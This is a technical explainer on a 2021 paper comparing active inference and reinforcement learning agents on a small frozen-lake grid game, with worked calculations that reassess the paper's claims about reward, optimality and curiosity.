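# Active inference and reinforcement learning compared: the 2021 paper by Sajid, Ball, Parr and Friston

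## The two frameworks and the game used to compare them

Reinforcement learning and active inference are two frameworks for describing how an agent, such as an animal, a person or a computer program, chooses its actions. In reinforcement learning (RL), which developed mainly in computer science, the agent learns to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Active inference comes from theoretical neuroscience, especially the work of Karl Friston at University College London. In this framework, the agent has a probabilistic model of its world, uses the model to update its beliefs, and picks the actions that minimize a quantity called expected free energy.

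*Active inference: demystified and compared* (Sajid, Ball, Parr and Friston, 2021) compares the two frameworks on one small grid game. The article was published in the journal *Neural Computation*, but it began as a tutorial, *Demystifying active inference*, which Noor Sajid posted on the preprint server arXiv on 24 September 2019. That first version was built around an active inference agent in a simulated T-maze. The paper was revised in January and October 2020, gaining its new title, the grid game and the RL agents in the process.

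The authors claim four advantages for active inference. An agent can act with purpose even without a reward function, because it values plans for what they would teach it. It can learn its own preferences from experience. Its exploration and pursuit of goals follow from the same objective, whereas RL designers usually add exploration by hand. The agent also accounts for uncertainty as it updates its beliefs, so it needs no separate mechanism to do so.

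### Reward

Sajid and colleagues take their definition of RL from the standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto (2018), whose opening chapter defines it as learning which actions to take to maximize a numerical reward signal. The agent has to discover which actions are right by trying them, and the reward for an action may come only many steps later. Most RL methods therefore estimate the value of a state, which is the total reward the agent can expect from that state onward.

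Some RL agents do this without any model of their surroundings. Q-learning, the best-known of these model-free methods, keeps a table with one number for every pair of state and action. Each number Q(s, a) estimates the future reward that follows from taking action a in state s. After every move the agent corrects one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η × (r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available in that state. The learning rate η sets the size of the correction, and the discount factor γ makes distant rewards count for less. Model-based RL agents also learn how the environment responds to their actions and use that knowledge to plan ahead. A Bayesian model-based agent keeps a probability distribution over possible models, so it can measure its uncertainty.

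All of these methods rest on a claim about goals that Sutton and Barto call the reward hypothesis. In their third chapter, *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, they state that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be well thought of as maximizing the expected sum of a number that the agent receives. They place the source of that number outside the agent, even when it is computed inside the agent's body, because the reward defines the task and the agent must not be able to change it at will.

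The reward hypothesis holds only under certain conditions. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, trace it to Sutton in 2004 and prove exactly when it holds for a reward that depends only on the agent's latest experience. Preferences over possible histories must satisfy the four standard axioms of expected utility theory (completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity), plus a fifth axiom about time. Under the fifth, adding the same experience to the start of two histories may only multiply the strength of the preference between them by a factor that depends on that experience. Someone who finds justice and mercy incomparable violates completeness. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, list the hypothesis among three habits of thought that have shaped the field. The other two are modelling environments more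 than agents, and treating learning as finding a solution to a task when it might be better to treat it as adaptation.

### Beliefs, surprise and free energy

In active inference, the agent cannot see the state of the world, s, directly and receives only an observation, o. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (Da Costa, Parr and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a heat source, where the sensation of warmth is the observation and the temperature of the source is the hidden state. Engineers call a step-by-step decision problem of this kind a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP.

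To get from warmth to temperature the agent needs a generative model, which is a joint probability distribution over states and observations:

P(o, s) = P(o | s) P(s)

The first factor gives the probability of each observation in each state, and the second gives the agent's belief about the state before it makes an observation. For problems that unfold over time, the model also includes the probability of moving from one state to another under each action. The agent then uses the model to infer the hidden state from what it observes. If it feels warmth, it works out which temperatures would have made warmth likely and forms a new belief, a distribution Q(s) over hidden states.

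An observation that the model makes improbable carries a high surprise, in a purely technical sense of the word:

surprise = −log P(o)

Surprise is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. An observation with probability one half has about 0.69 nats of surprise, and one with probability 0.01 has about 4.6. According to Da Costa and colleagues, a living thing has to keep its surprise low to survive, because it must hold its temperature, blood chemistry and so on within a narrow range, and readings within that range are likely under its model.

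Computing P(o) exactly means summing over every hidden state that could have produced the observation, and in a realistic model there are far too many. So the agent works with variational free energy, a quantity it can compute and that never falls below the surprise:

F = KL(Q(s) ‖ P(s | o)) − log P(o)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. It is zero when the two match and positive otherwise, so F is an upper bound on the surprise. The agent adjusts Q to shrink the first term, which moves its belief towards the one Bayes' rule would give. At the minimum, F equals the surprise. Machine learning researchers use the same quantity with its sign reversed and call it the evidence lower bound, so up to this point active inference uses the same mathematics as ordinary approximate Bayesian statistics.

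### Expected free energy

Variational free energy scores beliefs about observations that the agent already has. To choose an action, the agent needs a score for observations it has not made yet, and this is the job of expected free energy, G. Sajid and colleagues get from F to G in two moves, which they call heuristic. They average over the observations that a plan would probably produce, and they replace the agent's plain model of the world with one tilted towards a desired state of affairs, C:

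G(π) = E[log Q(s | π) − log P(o, s | C)]

The symbol π stands for a plan, and the sum runs over the time steps that the plan covers. The new term, P(o | C), represents the agent's prior preferences as a probability distribution over observations, in which higher probability means more preferred. It is easy to confuse with the P(o) in the formula for surprise, which is how likely an observation is under the agent's model of the world, and some of the earlier literature writes both the same way. A designer uses P(o | C) to specify what an RL designer would specify in the reward function.

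G becomes easier to read once it is split in two. The first split is

G(π) = −(pragmatic value) − (epistemic value)

Pragmatic value is the expected log-preference, E[log P(o | C)], so it is high when the plan should lead to observations the agent prefers. Epistemic value is the expected information gain: how far, on average, the agent's belief about the hidden states will shift once it sees what the plan brings. A low G is good, and a plan can earn one by getting what the agent wants or by teaching it something. Both values come in nats, which lets the agent add them up without an exchange rate. (Strictly, this form is a lower bound on G, because the derivation substitutes the agent's own approximate beliefs for the exact ones.)

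The second split arranges the same two values differently:

G(π) = risk + ambiguity

Risk is the divergence KL(Q(o | π) ‖ P(o | C)) between the observations the agent predicts under the plan and those it prefers. Sajid and colleagues call it expected cost, while Da Costa and colleagues call it risk. Because risk compares two distributions, a plan can score badly for producing the preferred outcomes in the wrong proportions. Ambiguity is the uncertainty about observations that would remain even if the agent knew the hidden state. A dark room is ambiguous because everything in it looks much alike, so an agent that minimizes ambiguity will turn on the light. The two splits are equivalent because information gain equals the total uncertainty about what the agent will observe, minus the ambiguity. The first split includes that total in epistemic value, and the second includes it in risk.

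Once every plan has its G, the agent turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax function:

P(π) ∝ exp(−G(π) / temperature)

The agent gives the plan with the lowest G the highest probability. It almost always follows that plan when the temperature is low, and chooses more evenly among the plans as the temperature rises. Once it has observations, it also weighs how well each plan fits them. It repeats the search at every time step, so it can change plans partway through.

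In active inference, a "policy" is a sequence of actions, such as right, right, down, whereas Sutton and Barto use the word for a rule that maps each state to an action. The two meanings coincide only when the sequence is one action long. "Plan" is a clearer word for the active inference sense.

Sajid and colleagues argue by reductio that an agent should expect itself to follow plans with low G. If an agent minimized free energy but did not expect to choose plans that do so, it would infer and carry out other plans, and so would not be a free-energy-minimizing agent. They concede that this argument leaves open how to construct G. Beren Millidge and colleagues had proposed a different functional, without the ambiguity term, which by Sajid and colleagues' account yields agents that do not seek information. Sajid and colleagues keep the term because their subject is curious agents, so although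 curiosity follows from G, they chose this G partly for that reason.

### The frozen lake

The game is a cut-down version of FrozenLake, one of the practice environments in OpenAI's Gym, a software library for testing RL agents. The agent has to cross a frozen lake to fetch a Frisbee without falling through a hole in the ice. The lake is a grid of three by three squares, numbered from 1 to 9 along the rows:

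| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (start) | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 5 | 6 (goal or hole) |
| 7 | 8 (hole or goal) | 9 |

The agent always starts on square 1 and moves left, right, up or down. If it walks into the edge, it stays where it is. The Frisbee is on square 6 and the hole on square 8, or the other way round. Both squares are three moves from the start, and stepping on either one ends the episode, which otherwise ends after 15 moves. Reaching the Frisbee scores 100. The other squares give no clue to the arrangement, so the agent can find out only by stepping onto square 6 or 8.

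Sajid and colleagues ran every agent through 500 consecutive episodes and repeated the whole run 200 times. In the stationary version, the Frisbee stays on square 6. In the non-stationary version, it starts there and swaps places with the hole at episodes 21, 121, 141, 251 and 451. The paper's results table labels the two versions "deterministic" and "stochastic", which is a little misleading because the swaps happen at fixed episodes, not at random.

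All agents are scored the same way, but the score measures what RL agents are built to maximize. Sajid, Ball, Parr and Friston point out that the best behaviour for an active inference agent also depends on the information it gains, which the 100 points do not reward.

### The five agents

Two of the agents use Q-learning, with a learning rate of 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.99, and differ only in how they explore. One makes a random move 10% of the time for the whole run. The other starts with entirely random moves and reduces their share to zero as the run goes on. Each agent has only its table of numbers, which doesn't represent the rule that a Frisbee on square 6 implies a hole on square 8.

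The Bayesian RL agent keeps probability distributions over the effects of its moves and the location of the reward. Both are Beta distributions, which amount to running counts of evidence for and against, with each count starting at 1. The agent explores by Thompson sampling. It draws a possible world at random from its beliefs and acts as if that world were real, so its behaviour varies more when it is less certain. The textbook method acts on a single draw, but the version in the paper draws 50 possible worlds per episode, solves each of them, and averages the resulting action values, with a discount factor of 0.9. This averaging removes most of the randomness that Thompson sampling relies on for exploration.

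The active inference agent has a richer model of the game, with 18 hidden states that combine nine locations with two contexts. The context is whether the Frisbee is on square 6 or square 8. The agent cannot change the context and initially gives each one a probability of one half. At every step it observes its position and a score, which can be positive, negative or neutral. Its model already specifies, with high confidence, how moves work and what score each location brings in each context, so it only has to learn the context. Its belief about the context at the end of an episode becomes its starting belief in the next. The Bayesian RL agent has no context variable and must infer the Frisbee's location from its reward counts.

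Sajid and colleagues set this agent's preferences to +4 nats for a positive score and −4 nats for a negative one. These values are logarithms, so the agent treats the Frisbee as e⁸ (about 3,000) times more probable than the hole.

A small calculation shows how the parts of G combine. It counts only the step on which the agent arrives, sets the neutral score at zero nats, and uses a temperature of 1. Before the agent knows the context, a plan that leads to square 6 has an even chance of +4 and −4, so its pragmatic value is zero. But the plan will reveal the context, which provides ln 2, or 0.69 nats, of information, so its G is −0.69. A plan that only wanders over safe ice has a G of zero. The softmax therefore makes the trip to square 6 twice as probable as the wandering. Once the agent has learned that the Frisbee is on square 6, the trip provides no further information, but its pragmatic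 value is now 4 nats and the ratio rises to about 55 to 1. Ambiguity has little effect on G in this game because the hidden state almost completely determines what the agent will see.

The fifth agent, which the paper calls the null model, is the same active inference agent with flat preferences. Every log-preference is zero, so it does not prefer the Frisbee to the hole or bare ice. It still distinguishes positive scores from negative ones and learns from the difference. Because pragmatic value is the same for every plan, the agent chooses between plans only by information gain.

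## Does minimizing expected free energy include maximizing reward?

The null agent on the frozen lake has flat preferences and acts only on epistemic value. Sajid and colleagues also consider the reverse case, an agent that keeps its preferences and ignores epistemic value. They argue that this agent maximizes expected reward and conclude that RL is a limiting or special case of active inference.

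### The special-case argument

The argument starts from the premise that a designer can write any reward function as a log-preference. Given a reward r(o) for each observation, the designer sets

P(o | C) = exp(λ × r(o)) / Z

Here Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one, and λ, the preference precision, controls how strongly the agent favours high-reward outcomes. The log-preference is λ × r(o) − log Z. Since log Z is the same for every plan of a given length, ranking those plans by expected log-preference gives the same order as ranking them by expected reward.

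The other premise is the first split of G, in which G is the negative of the sum of pragmatic and epistemic value. If we remove the epistemic value, minimizing G means maximizing pragmatic value, which is the expected log-preference and therefore the expected reward.

Researchers commonly translate between rewards and preferences. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (2025) notes that larger active inference systems often receive the environment's reward as an additional observation, with high values marked as preferred.

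The algebra is correct, but it proves less than the phrase "special case" suggests. It covers what the agent optimizes, not how it learns. Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020) point out in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* that every active inference agent has a generative model, which Q-learning lacks. Also, any objective that adds a term to reward reduces to reward when that term is deleted, even if the term is a bonus for standing on blue squares. It would be more informative to know when an agent that minimizes the whole of G also maximizes reward.

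### The reward-shaping test

Sajid and colleagues tested the translation on the stationary lake, where the Frisbee stays on square 6. They varied the rewards for the Frisbee, the hole and ordinary ice, and converted each set into preferences with the same relative weights. A reward of −100, for example, became a log-preference of −log 5, or about −1.6 nats. They ran 100 agents of each type for 100 episodes, and evaluated Q-learning without its random moves. These are the average scores for the five settings that contain a non-zero reward, with the average number of moves in brackets:

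| Frisbee | Hole | Other ice | Q-learning | Bayesian RL | Active inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −100 | 0 | 95.56 (3.53) | 99.77 (3.02) | 99.52 (3.03) |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 95.32 (3.58) | 99.74 (3.00) | 99.50 (3.07) |
| 100 | 0 | −10 | 96.00 (3.48) | 99.89 (3.00) | 99.47 (3.00) |
| 100 | −100 | −10 | 96.47 (3.42) | 99.79 (3.01) | 99.58 (3.00) |
| 0 | −100 | 0 | 0.00 (15.00) | 0.00 (15.00) | 0.00 (15.00) |

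Whenever reaching the Frisbee earns a reward, the two agents with beliefs behave almost identically. The Q-learning agent does a little worse, and takes slightly shorter routes when it loses 10 points for each step on the ice.

The active inference scores are about as high as possible. An agent that guesses between squares 6 and 8 in its first episode and makes no mistakes after that would average 99.5 over 100 episodes. Bayesian RL scores slightly higher than guessing should allow, and the paper does not explain why. A slight preference for square 6 in the first episode would be enough to produce the difference.

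In the last setting, the agents have a reason to avoid the hole but no reason to fetch the Frisbee. Q-learning never earns a positive reward, so it doesn't learn to seek the goal. The other two agents know that the hole is on square 6 or square 8, but not which, so they avoid both squares and wander until the 15 moves run out. For the active inference agent, moving to square 6 carries an even chance of a 1.6-nat penalty, so its pragmatic value is −0.80 nats. The expected information gain is 0.69 nats, slightly too little to offset this. The agent's model also treats the hole as a place it cannot leave, so the penalty recurs at every later step of the plan, while the information is gained only once. Because the score counts Frisbees, which the agents had no reason to fetch, their zero scores don't indicate failure.

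Sajid and colleagues interpret these results as showing an implicit equivalence between active inference and Bayesian model-based RL. They caution that the equivalence depends on the environment, and that the two might behave differently in a maze with a noisy attractor and no reward. The lake was unlikely to reveal a difference because the squares that hold the reward also hold the information, so an agent would make the same trip under either objective when the Frisbee is worth 100 points.

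### Matching a distribution and maximizing reward

The two objectives can differ even when nothing is hidden. Suppose an agent's preferences are 80% tea and 20% coffee. One vending machine always gives tea, and another gives tea 80% of the time and coffee 20% of the time. If the log-preferences are rewards, the first machine is better, with an expected reward of −0.22 against −0.50. But an agent that minimizes G picks the second machine, because its drinks match the preferred distribution exactly, so its risk is zero. The first machine has a risk of 0.22 nats because it never gives coffee.

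Sajid and colleagues call the distinction between reward and preference false in one sense, since each can be rewritten as the other. But they also say that maximizing reward means spending all one's time in the best state, whereas matching a distribution means visiting states in proportion to their preferred probability. Some RL algorithms also match a distribution, including state marginal matching.

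The second machine's output has an entropy (a measure of how unpredictable an outcome is) of 0.50 nats, which exactly offsets its lower expected reward. In the other split of G, those 0.50 nats count as epistemic value, because the agent learns which drink it got. Epistemic value can therefore be present even when there are no hidden states, as long as the future is random. In *Sophisticated Inference*, Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2020) describe RL and optimal control as what remains of active inference when one ignores uncertainty about hidden states. That is right only if one also ignores randomness in what happens next.

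Active inference is closer to maximum-entropy RL, also known as control as inference, which rewards an agent for keeping its behaviour varied as well as for collecting reward. An appendix to *Mind Dreamer* (2026) derives maximum-entropy RL from expected free energy (G) by making preferences proportional to exponentiated reward and letting the information term go to zero. *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* (2026) cites work by Beren Millidge and colleagues, who identify the main difference between the two approaches as how reward enters the model. Active inference puts reward in the prior over outcomes, while control as inference adds separate variables that represent whether the agent is acting optimally.

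On the frozen lake, this difference disappears after the first episode. The agent then knows where the Frisbee is and its moves are almost certain to work, so each plan has one predictable outcome and almost no entropy. Matching the preferences as closely as possible then means going to the most preferred square.

### How strong the preferences have to be

How far an active inference agent departs from maximizing reward depends on λ. Here is an invented example, with numbers from none of the papers. Action A gives a sure reward of 0.5 and no information. Action B gives +4 or −4 with equal odds, and the result reveals a hidden fact worth ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The agent adds λ times the expected reward to the information gain:

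- At λ = 1, A is worth 0.5 and B is worth 0.69, so the agent picks B.
- At λ = 2, A is worth 1.0 and B is still worth 0.69, so it picks A.

The switch happens at λ = 0.69 / 0.5, or about 1.39. An agent that maximizes reward on a single choice picks A at every λ, because B's expected reward is zero.

Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, gives the general rule that the agent maximizes reward plus 1/λ times information gain. Although both terms of G are measured in nats, the designer still has to decide how many nats a reward is worth, and λ expresses that choice. Sajid and colleagues say that active inference has no parameter for weighting reward against information, but they concede that the precision of the agent's priors plays a similar role.

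Da Costa and colleagues prove what happens as λ, which they write as β, goes to infinity. In a fully observed problem there is no ambiguity, so G is just the divergence between the states the agent predicts and the states it prefers. With preferences proportional to exp(λ × reward), it becomes

G = −λ × E[R] − H + constant

where E[R] is the expected total reward of a sequence of actions and H is the entropy of the states it leads to. As λ grows, the reward term grows with it, while the entropy term stays the same size. In the limit, every sequence that minimizes G also maximizes expected reward. If several sequences tie on reward, the agent picks the one with the highest entropy, which the authors describe as keeping its options open.

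In a finite problem, a large finite λ is enough. The entropy cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of possible state sequences, so it can change the choice only if the rewards are close. The same reasoning gives the threshold of 1.39 in the example, where the information is at most 0.69 nats and the gap in reward is 0.5. But no single λ works for every problem, because the gap in reward can be arbitrarily small.

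The result extends to POMDPs, where G also includes ambiguity, if the agent's inference is exact. The agent must also know how its actions change the world and which states carry reward. Da Costa and colleagues note that the problem is one of reinforcement learning when these are unknown and stochastic control when they are known. So the theorem covers planning with a known model, not the trial-and-error learning in Sutton and Barto's definition of reinforcement learning.

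The proof also uses very little that is specific to active inference. Any bonus of limited size, including the one for blue squares, would lose its influence in the same way if the designer kept scaling up the reward. The theorem gives precise conditions under which active inference maximizes reward, but expected free energy isn't special in having this property.

### Planning more than one step ahead

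An agent is Bellman optimal if it earns the highest possible expected total reward from every state and at every time. An agent that follows the best fixed sequence of actions may fall short of this, because the best later actions can depend on what happens along the way. A Bellman optimal agent can find its actions by backward induction, which the mathematician Ernst Zermelo used in 1913 to study chess. The agent first works out the best last action for every state it might be in. It then works out the best second-to-last action, assuming it will take the best last one, and continues back to the present.

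Standard active inference instead scores a first action by adding up exp(−G) over all the plans that begin with it, including plans the agent would abandon after new observations. Da Costa and colleagues prove that, as λ goes to infinity, this scheme is Bellman optimal when the agent plans one step ahead, but they show that this guarantee does not hold for longer plans.

In the invented example, an agent limited to fixed plans can miss the highest expected reward. Suppose the agent now chooses twice, and B gives the same reward each time. The best fixed plan is to choose A twice, for an expected total of 1.0. Choosing each action once gives 0.5, and choosing B twice gives zero. But an agent that can react to the first reward should start with B, then choose B again if the reward was +4 or switch to A if it was −4. Its expected total is 0 + ½ × 4 + ½ × 0.5 = 2.25.

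With a large λ, the standard agent chooses A first and misses this. It would replan after seeing the result of B, but it doesn't take that into account when making its first choice. At λ = 0.5, the information bonus would have led it to choose B first. Raising λ therefore makes the agent maximize reward when it has one choice, but earn less when it has two.

Sophisticated inference fixes this by defining G recursively:

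G(action now) = risk + ambiguity at the next step + E[G(best next action)]

The average is over what the agent might observe next, and the "best" next action is the one with the lowest G given the beliefs the agent would then hold. Friston and colleagues describe the new question as "what would I believe about what would happen if I did that". In the example, the sophisticated agent predicts that it will know B's reward before it chooses again, so it starts with B even when λ is very large. Da Costa and colleagues prove that in fully observed problems, as λ goes to infinity, this scheme coincides with backward induction and is Bellman optimal over any finite number of steps. They extend this conclusion to POMDPs when inference is exact. Friston and colleagues' published scheme generally uses approximate inference to reduce computation, so how much reward it collects in practice depends on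 how good the approximation is.

Friston and colleagues illustrate the idea with a three-armed slot machine. One outer arm pays and the other loses, and the player cannot switch between them after choosing one. The middle arm pays nothing but reveals which outer arm is the good one. A standard active inference agent pulls the middle arm because it is informative. A sophisticated agent also foresees that it will then be able to pick the winner. Friston and colleagues say the game confounds agents based on Bayesian decision theory because every sequence of moves has the same expected payoff, but this is true only of sequences fixed in advance. An RL agent that plans over its future beliefs would also pull the middle arm, because pulling it and then choosing the arm it reveals earns more than any fixed sequence. Friston and colleagues say that sophisticated inference recovers this kind of RL,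 known as Bayes-adaptive RL, in the limit of large λ.

The 2021 paper describes the plans that active inference selects as Bellman optimal for one time step and "Bayes-optimal" for longer horizons. The one-step claim agrees with the theorem but omits the condition on λ. At λ = 1, the agent in the example picks B, which is not Bellman optimal even for a single choice. "Bayes-optimal" means that the agent fulfils its prior beliefs and minimizes free energy, regardless of how much reward it earns. Sajid and colleagues also write that active inference "dispenses with the Bellman optimality principle" in favour of a variational principle of least action. To maximize reward over several steps, sophisticated inference returns to Bellman's principle, using a recursion with the same form as backward induction but with G in place of reward.

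### Expected free energy as a kind of reward

Da Costa and colleagues say that expected free energy "subsumes" several objectives from statistics, machine learning and psychology, and they recover expected utility, the basis of RL, by removing terms. But the containment can also run the other way. Wei writes minus G as a reward that depends on the agent's belief b and its action a:

R(b, a) = expected log-preference + information gain

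The agent then maximizes the sum of these rewards, as an RL agent would. Wei proves that a rule mapping beliefs to actions can achieve the same G as the best fixed sequence of actions. In the standard scheme, the beliefs in this formula are open-loop: the agent predicts future states without accounting for what it will observe along the way. In sophisticated inference they are closed-loop, and apart from the information bonus, the problem is the same one the Bayes-optimal RL policy solves.

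No reward attached to states or observations could replace the information bonus, because the bonus depends on what the agent believes. Two agents on the same square can receive different bonuses. On the frozen lake, visiting square 6 gives an agent no information if it already knows the context, whichever context it is, and 0.69 nats if it considers the two contexts equally likely. An ordinary reward that was zero in both contexts would still average to zero when the agent was uncertain.

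Planning researchers had already allowed for rewards of this kind. In a ρ-POMDP, which Mauricio Araya and colleagues introduced in 2010, the reward is a function of the agent's belief, and a typical use is exploring an area to reduce uncertainty about it. Wei notes that the usual ρ-POMDP reward depends on how certain the agent is, while information gain depends on how much more certain it becomes, so an agent that starts out ignorant can get more reward from information gain. Wei warns that collecting information may therefore distract an active inference agent from its task.

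*Active Inference as a Convex Markov Decision Process* (Milosevic, Hinrichs and Scherf, 2026) places active inference in a different family, convex Markov decision processes, a recent generalization of RL in which ordinary reward is the linear case. The paper considers agents whose actions depend on the current state and whose model stays fixed while they plan. It describes their behavior by the probability, at each time step, that the agent will be in a given state and take a given action. Expected reward is a linear function of these probabilities, because it is the sum of each probability multiplied by its reward. The preference and ambiguity terms in G are also linear. The only nonlinear term is the entropy of the states, which makes G a convex function.

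The drawback is that the reward for reaching a state now depends on the agent's behaviour. Milosevic and colleagues show that it equals the preference for the state, minus the logarithm of the probability of being there, minus one. The logarithmic term works like surprise, so the reward for a state falls as the agent goes there more often. A fixed table of state values cannot capture this, but they find the best behaviour by solving a series of ordinary entropy-regularized RL problems and updating the rewards after each one. On a five-by-five grid where the agent preferred squares near a goal, an agent using their method spread its visits across the grid, while an RL agent took the direct path.

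Whether active inference contains RL therefore depends on what counts as a reward. On Sutton and Barto's definition, in which reward comes from outside the agent, expected free energy is the broader objective, and it approaches expected reward as λ grows. If rewards may depend on beliefs, as in a ρ-POMDP, expected free energy is one reward function among many, and a designer could equally weight information differently or leave it out. If the objective may depend on how often the agent visits each state, expected reward and expected free energy both belong to the same larger class of objectives.

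## Exploration: what the experiments show and what they do not

The frozen lake puts the reward and the information on the same two squares, so a score alone cannot show whether curiosity or the Frisbee drew an agent there. Scores are nevertheless the main evidence that Sajid and colleagues offer on how their five agents cope with uncertainty. These are the averages over 200 runs of 500 episodes, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

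| Agent | Frisbee stays on square 6 | Frisbee and hole swap five times |
|---|---|---|
| Active inference | 99.88 [99.64, 100.00] | 98.90 [98.00, 99.79] |
| Bayesian RL | 99.76 [99.45, 100.00] | 64.39 [60.33, 68.44] |
| Q-learning, 10% random moves | 97.79 [97.41, 98.16] | 66.08 [63.28, 68.88] |
| Q-learning, decaying random moves | 80.44 [78.96, 81.93] | 65.13 [62.57, 67.68] |
| Active inference, flat preferences (null) | 50.03 [49.70, 50.35] | 50.22 [49.89, 50.22] |

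(The last interval ends at its own mean, which is presumably a misprint.)

When the Frisbee stays put, an agent that guesses blindly once and then makes no mistakes would average 99.9 over 500 episodes. Active inference and Bayesian RL both score within a fraction of a point of that. The first Q-learning agent loses about two points to its random moves, and the second loses about twenty because all its moves are random at first. Active inference and Bayesian RL perform differently only when the Frisbee's location is swapped.

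### What the swaps measure

An agent that always walked to square 6 would score 48 in the version with swaps, because the Frisbee is there for 240 of the 500 episodes. The RL agents score only slightly higher. After the first swap, at episode 21, their scores stay low for about 40 episodes, while the active inference agent recovers after one episode.

The active inference agent recovers quickly because its model contains exactly two contexts. If the Frisbee is not on square 6, it must be on square 8. The Bayesian RL agent recovers more slowly because its counts give old evidence the same weight as new. After 20 successes on square 6, counts that started at 1 and 1 stand at 21 and 1, for an estimated success rate of 95%. The agent then needs 20 failures to bring that estimate down to 50%. Sajid and colleagues report that it needs more episodes to adapt after each successive swap, as its counts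 grow. Q-learning with 10% random moves adapts faster because each new result replaces half of the old value.

A much simpler rule, returning to the square that worked last time and switching after a failure, does as well as active inference. On average, it loses half an episode on the first guess and one episode at each of the five swaps. It therefore succeeds in 494.5 of 500 episodes, or 98.90%, the same as the active inference agent's score.

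The gap of more than 30 points therefore comes from the model the designers supplied, not from expected free energy. Information gain affects the agent's choice only while it is unsure of the context. After each swap it is still confident in the old context, so it walks to the old square to fetch the Frisbee and discovers the change by accident. An RL agent with the same two-context model could do the same.

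Sajid and colleagues did not test a Bayesian RL agent with explicit beliefs about hidden contexts, but they acknowledge that one might perform similarly to their own agent. They leave the comparison with richer RL agents as an open question. They also say that giving their own agent beliefs about the context turned a learning problem into one of planning as inference.

The main text gives no probability for a swap, so it does not explain how the agent allows for a change of context. If the agent carried its final beliefs unchanged into the next episode, it would be slow to adapt. Suppose each visit favours the true context by 1,000 to 1. After 20 visits, it would take 20 contrary visits to bring the odds back to even. But if the agent allows a 1% chance of a swap between episodes, it never starts an episode more than 99% sure, and a single contrary visit makes it about 91% sure of the new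 context. Since the agent in the experiment recovers after one episode, its code must allow for a change in some way.

### Behaviour without rewards

Removing the rewards should give a cleaner test of curiosity. Sajid and colleagues did this in the remaining setting of their reward-shaping experiment:

| Agent | Average score | Average moves |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.00 | 15.00 |
| Bayesian RL | 39.94 | 9.17 |
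| Active inference | 44.00 | 8.67 |

They conclude that the two agents with beliefs keep exploring, and suggest that this is because both have an objective that includes information gain. But the paper has no baseline for aimless movement. The following calculation, which is not from the paper, supplies one. It takes a walker that picks each of the four directions with equal probability, stays where it is when it bumps into the edge, and stops on square 6 or 8. Squares that mirror each other across the diagonal can share a row:

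| Current square | Stays put | Moves to another square | Episode ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 to square 2 or 4 | 0 |
| 2 or 4 | 1/4 | 1/4 to 1, 1/4 to 5, 1/4 to the nearer of 3 and 7 | 0 |
| 3 or 7 | 1/2 | 1/4 to the nearer of 2 and 4 | 1/4 |
| 5 | 0 | 1/2 to square 2 or 4 | 1/2 |

Square 9 does not appear because the walker cannot reach it without first stepping on 6 or 8. With these probabilities, a walker starting from square 1 finishes within three moves in 9% of episodes, within eight in 49% and within fifteen in 79%. By symmetry, half of the finished episodes end at the Frisbee. The walker therefore scores about 39.4 and averages 9.2 moves.

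Bayesian RL scored 39.94, close to the random walker's score of about 39, and averaged 9.17 moves, so its result is no evidence of information seeking. Q-learning's score of zero also means little. It went round in a circle because it made no random moves in this test and, without rewards, every entry in its table stays equal. If it had broken ties at random, it would have behaved exactly like the random walker.

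The active inference agent's score of 44.00 is higher than chance would easily explain, and it is puzzling. If this agent ends up on squares 6 and 8 equally often, it finishes 88% of its episodes. The null agent, which also has flat preferences, scored 50.03 in the main experiment, so it must have finished nearly all of its episodes. Yet once either agent knows the context, visiting those squares should provide no information, so it should wander like the random walker. Sajid and colleagues predict that purposeful behaviour will fade in this way, but the null agent's average of 50 over 500 episodes suggests that it didn't. Perhaps the agent begins each episode slightly unsure of the context again, which would also explain how it copes with swaps.

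Better evidence of curiosity comes from a separate set of 15 runs, in which the agent has no preferences and must learn what it will observe on each square, starting with equal counts for every possible observation. In the first episode it goes from square 1 to 2, 3 and 6 without visiting any square twice, and in the next four it takes new routes that do not overlap. A random walker would avoid bumping into an edge or repeating a square in only about 10% of episodes. If all 15 runs looked like the one shown in the paper, chance is not a plausible explanation.

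Sajid and colleagues say that RL could not motivate this behaviour, because the learning does not serve any reward, but they did not include an RL agent in these runs. An agent with a bonus for rarely visited squares, a standard addition in RL, would probably also avoid repeating itself on such a small grid. Sajid and colleagues cite work by Maell Cullen and colleagues (2018) on the video game Doom to support the value of curiosity in a harder game. Active inference agents did better in that work than otherwise identical agents without the epistemic term. That isolates the effect of the term, but it doesn't compare active inference with RL.

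### Information that pays for itself

Q-learning needs its designer to add exploration, since without random moves it may never find the reward. But Wei points out that the Bayes-optimal RL policy already balances exploration against reward. It gathers information whenever that information is likely to lead to enough reward later.

Suppose an agent can first read a cue or wait, and then go left or right. The reward is +4 on one side and −4 on the other, with even odds, and the cue reveals which is which. A closed-loop planner accounts for being able to choose the +4 side after reading the cue, so it values reading at 4 and waiting at 0. It will therefore read the cue even without curiosity. An open-loop planner compares fixed sequences such as "read, then left" and "wait, then left". Each has an expected reward of zero, so the planner has no preference for reading.

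Expected free energy adds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, for the information in the cue. (Going left or right would also reveal the answer, but that adds the same amount to every sequence.) The open-loop agent now reads the cue, replans, and collects the 4. This is the right choice, but the agent values the cue at 0.69 when it is actually worth 4.

The two values can lead to different choices if the cue has a price:

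- If reading costs 1, the cue is still worth 3 to the closed-loop planner. For the agent with the bonus, 0.69 no longer covers the cost, so it waits.
- If the stakes are only +0.1 and −0.1 and reading costs 0.5, reading loses 0.4 overall. The agent with the bonus reads the cue anyway, because 0.69 exceeds 0.5.

The second case is the kind of distraction that Wei warns of when preferences are weak.

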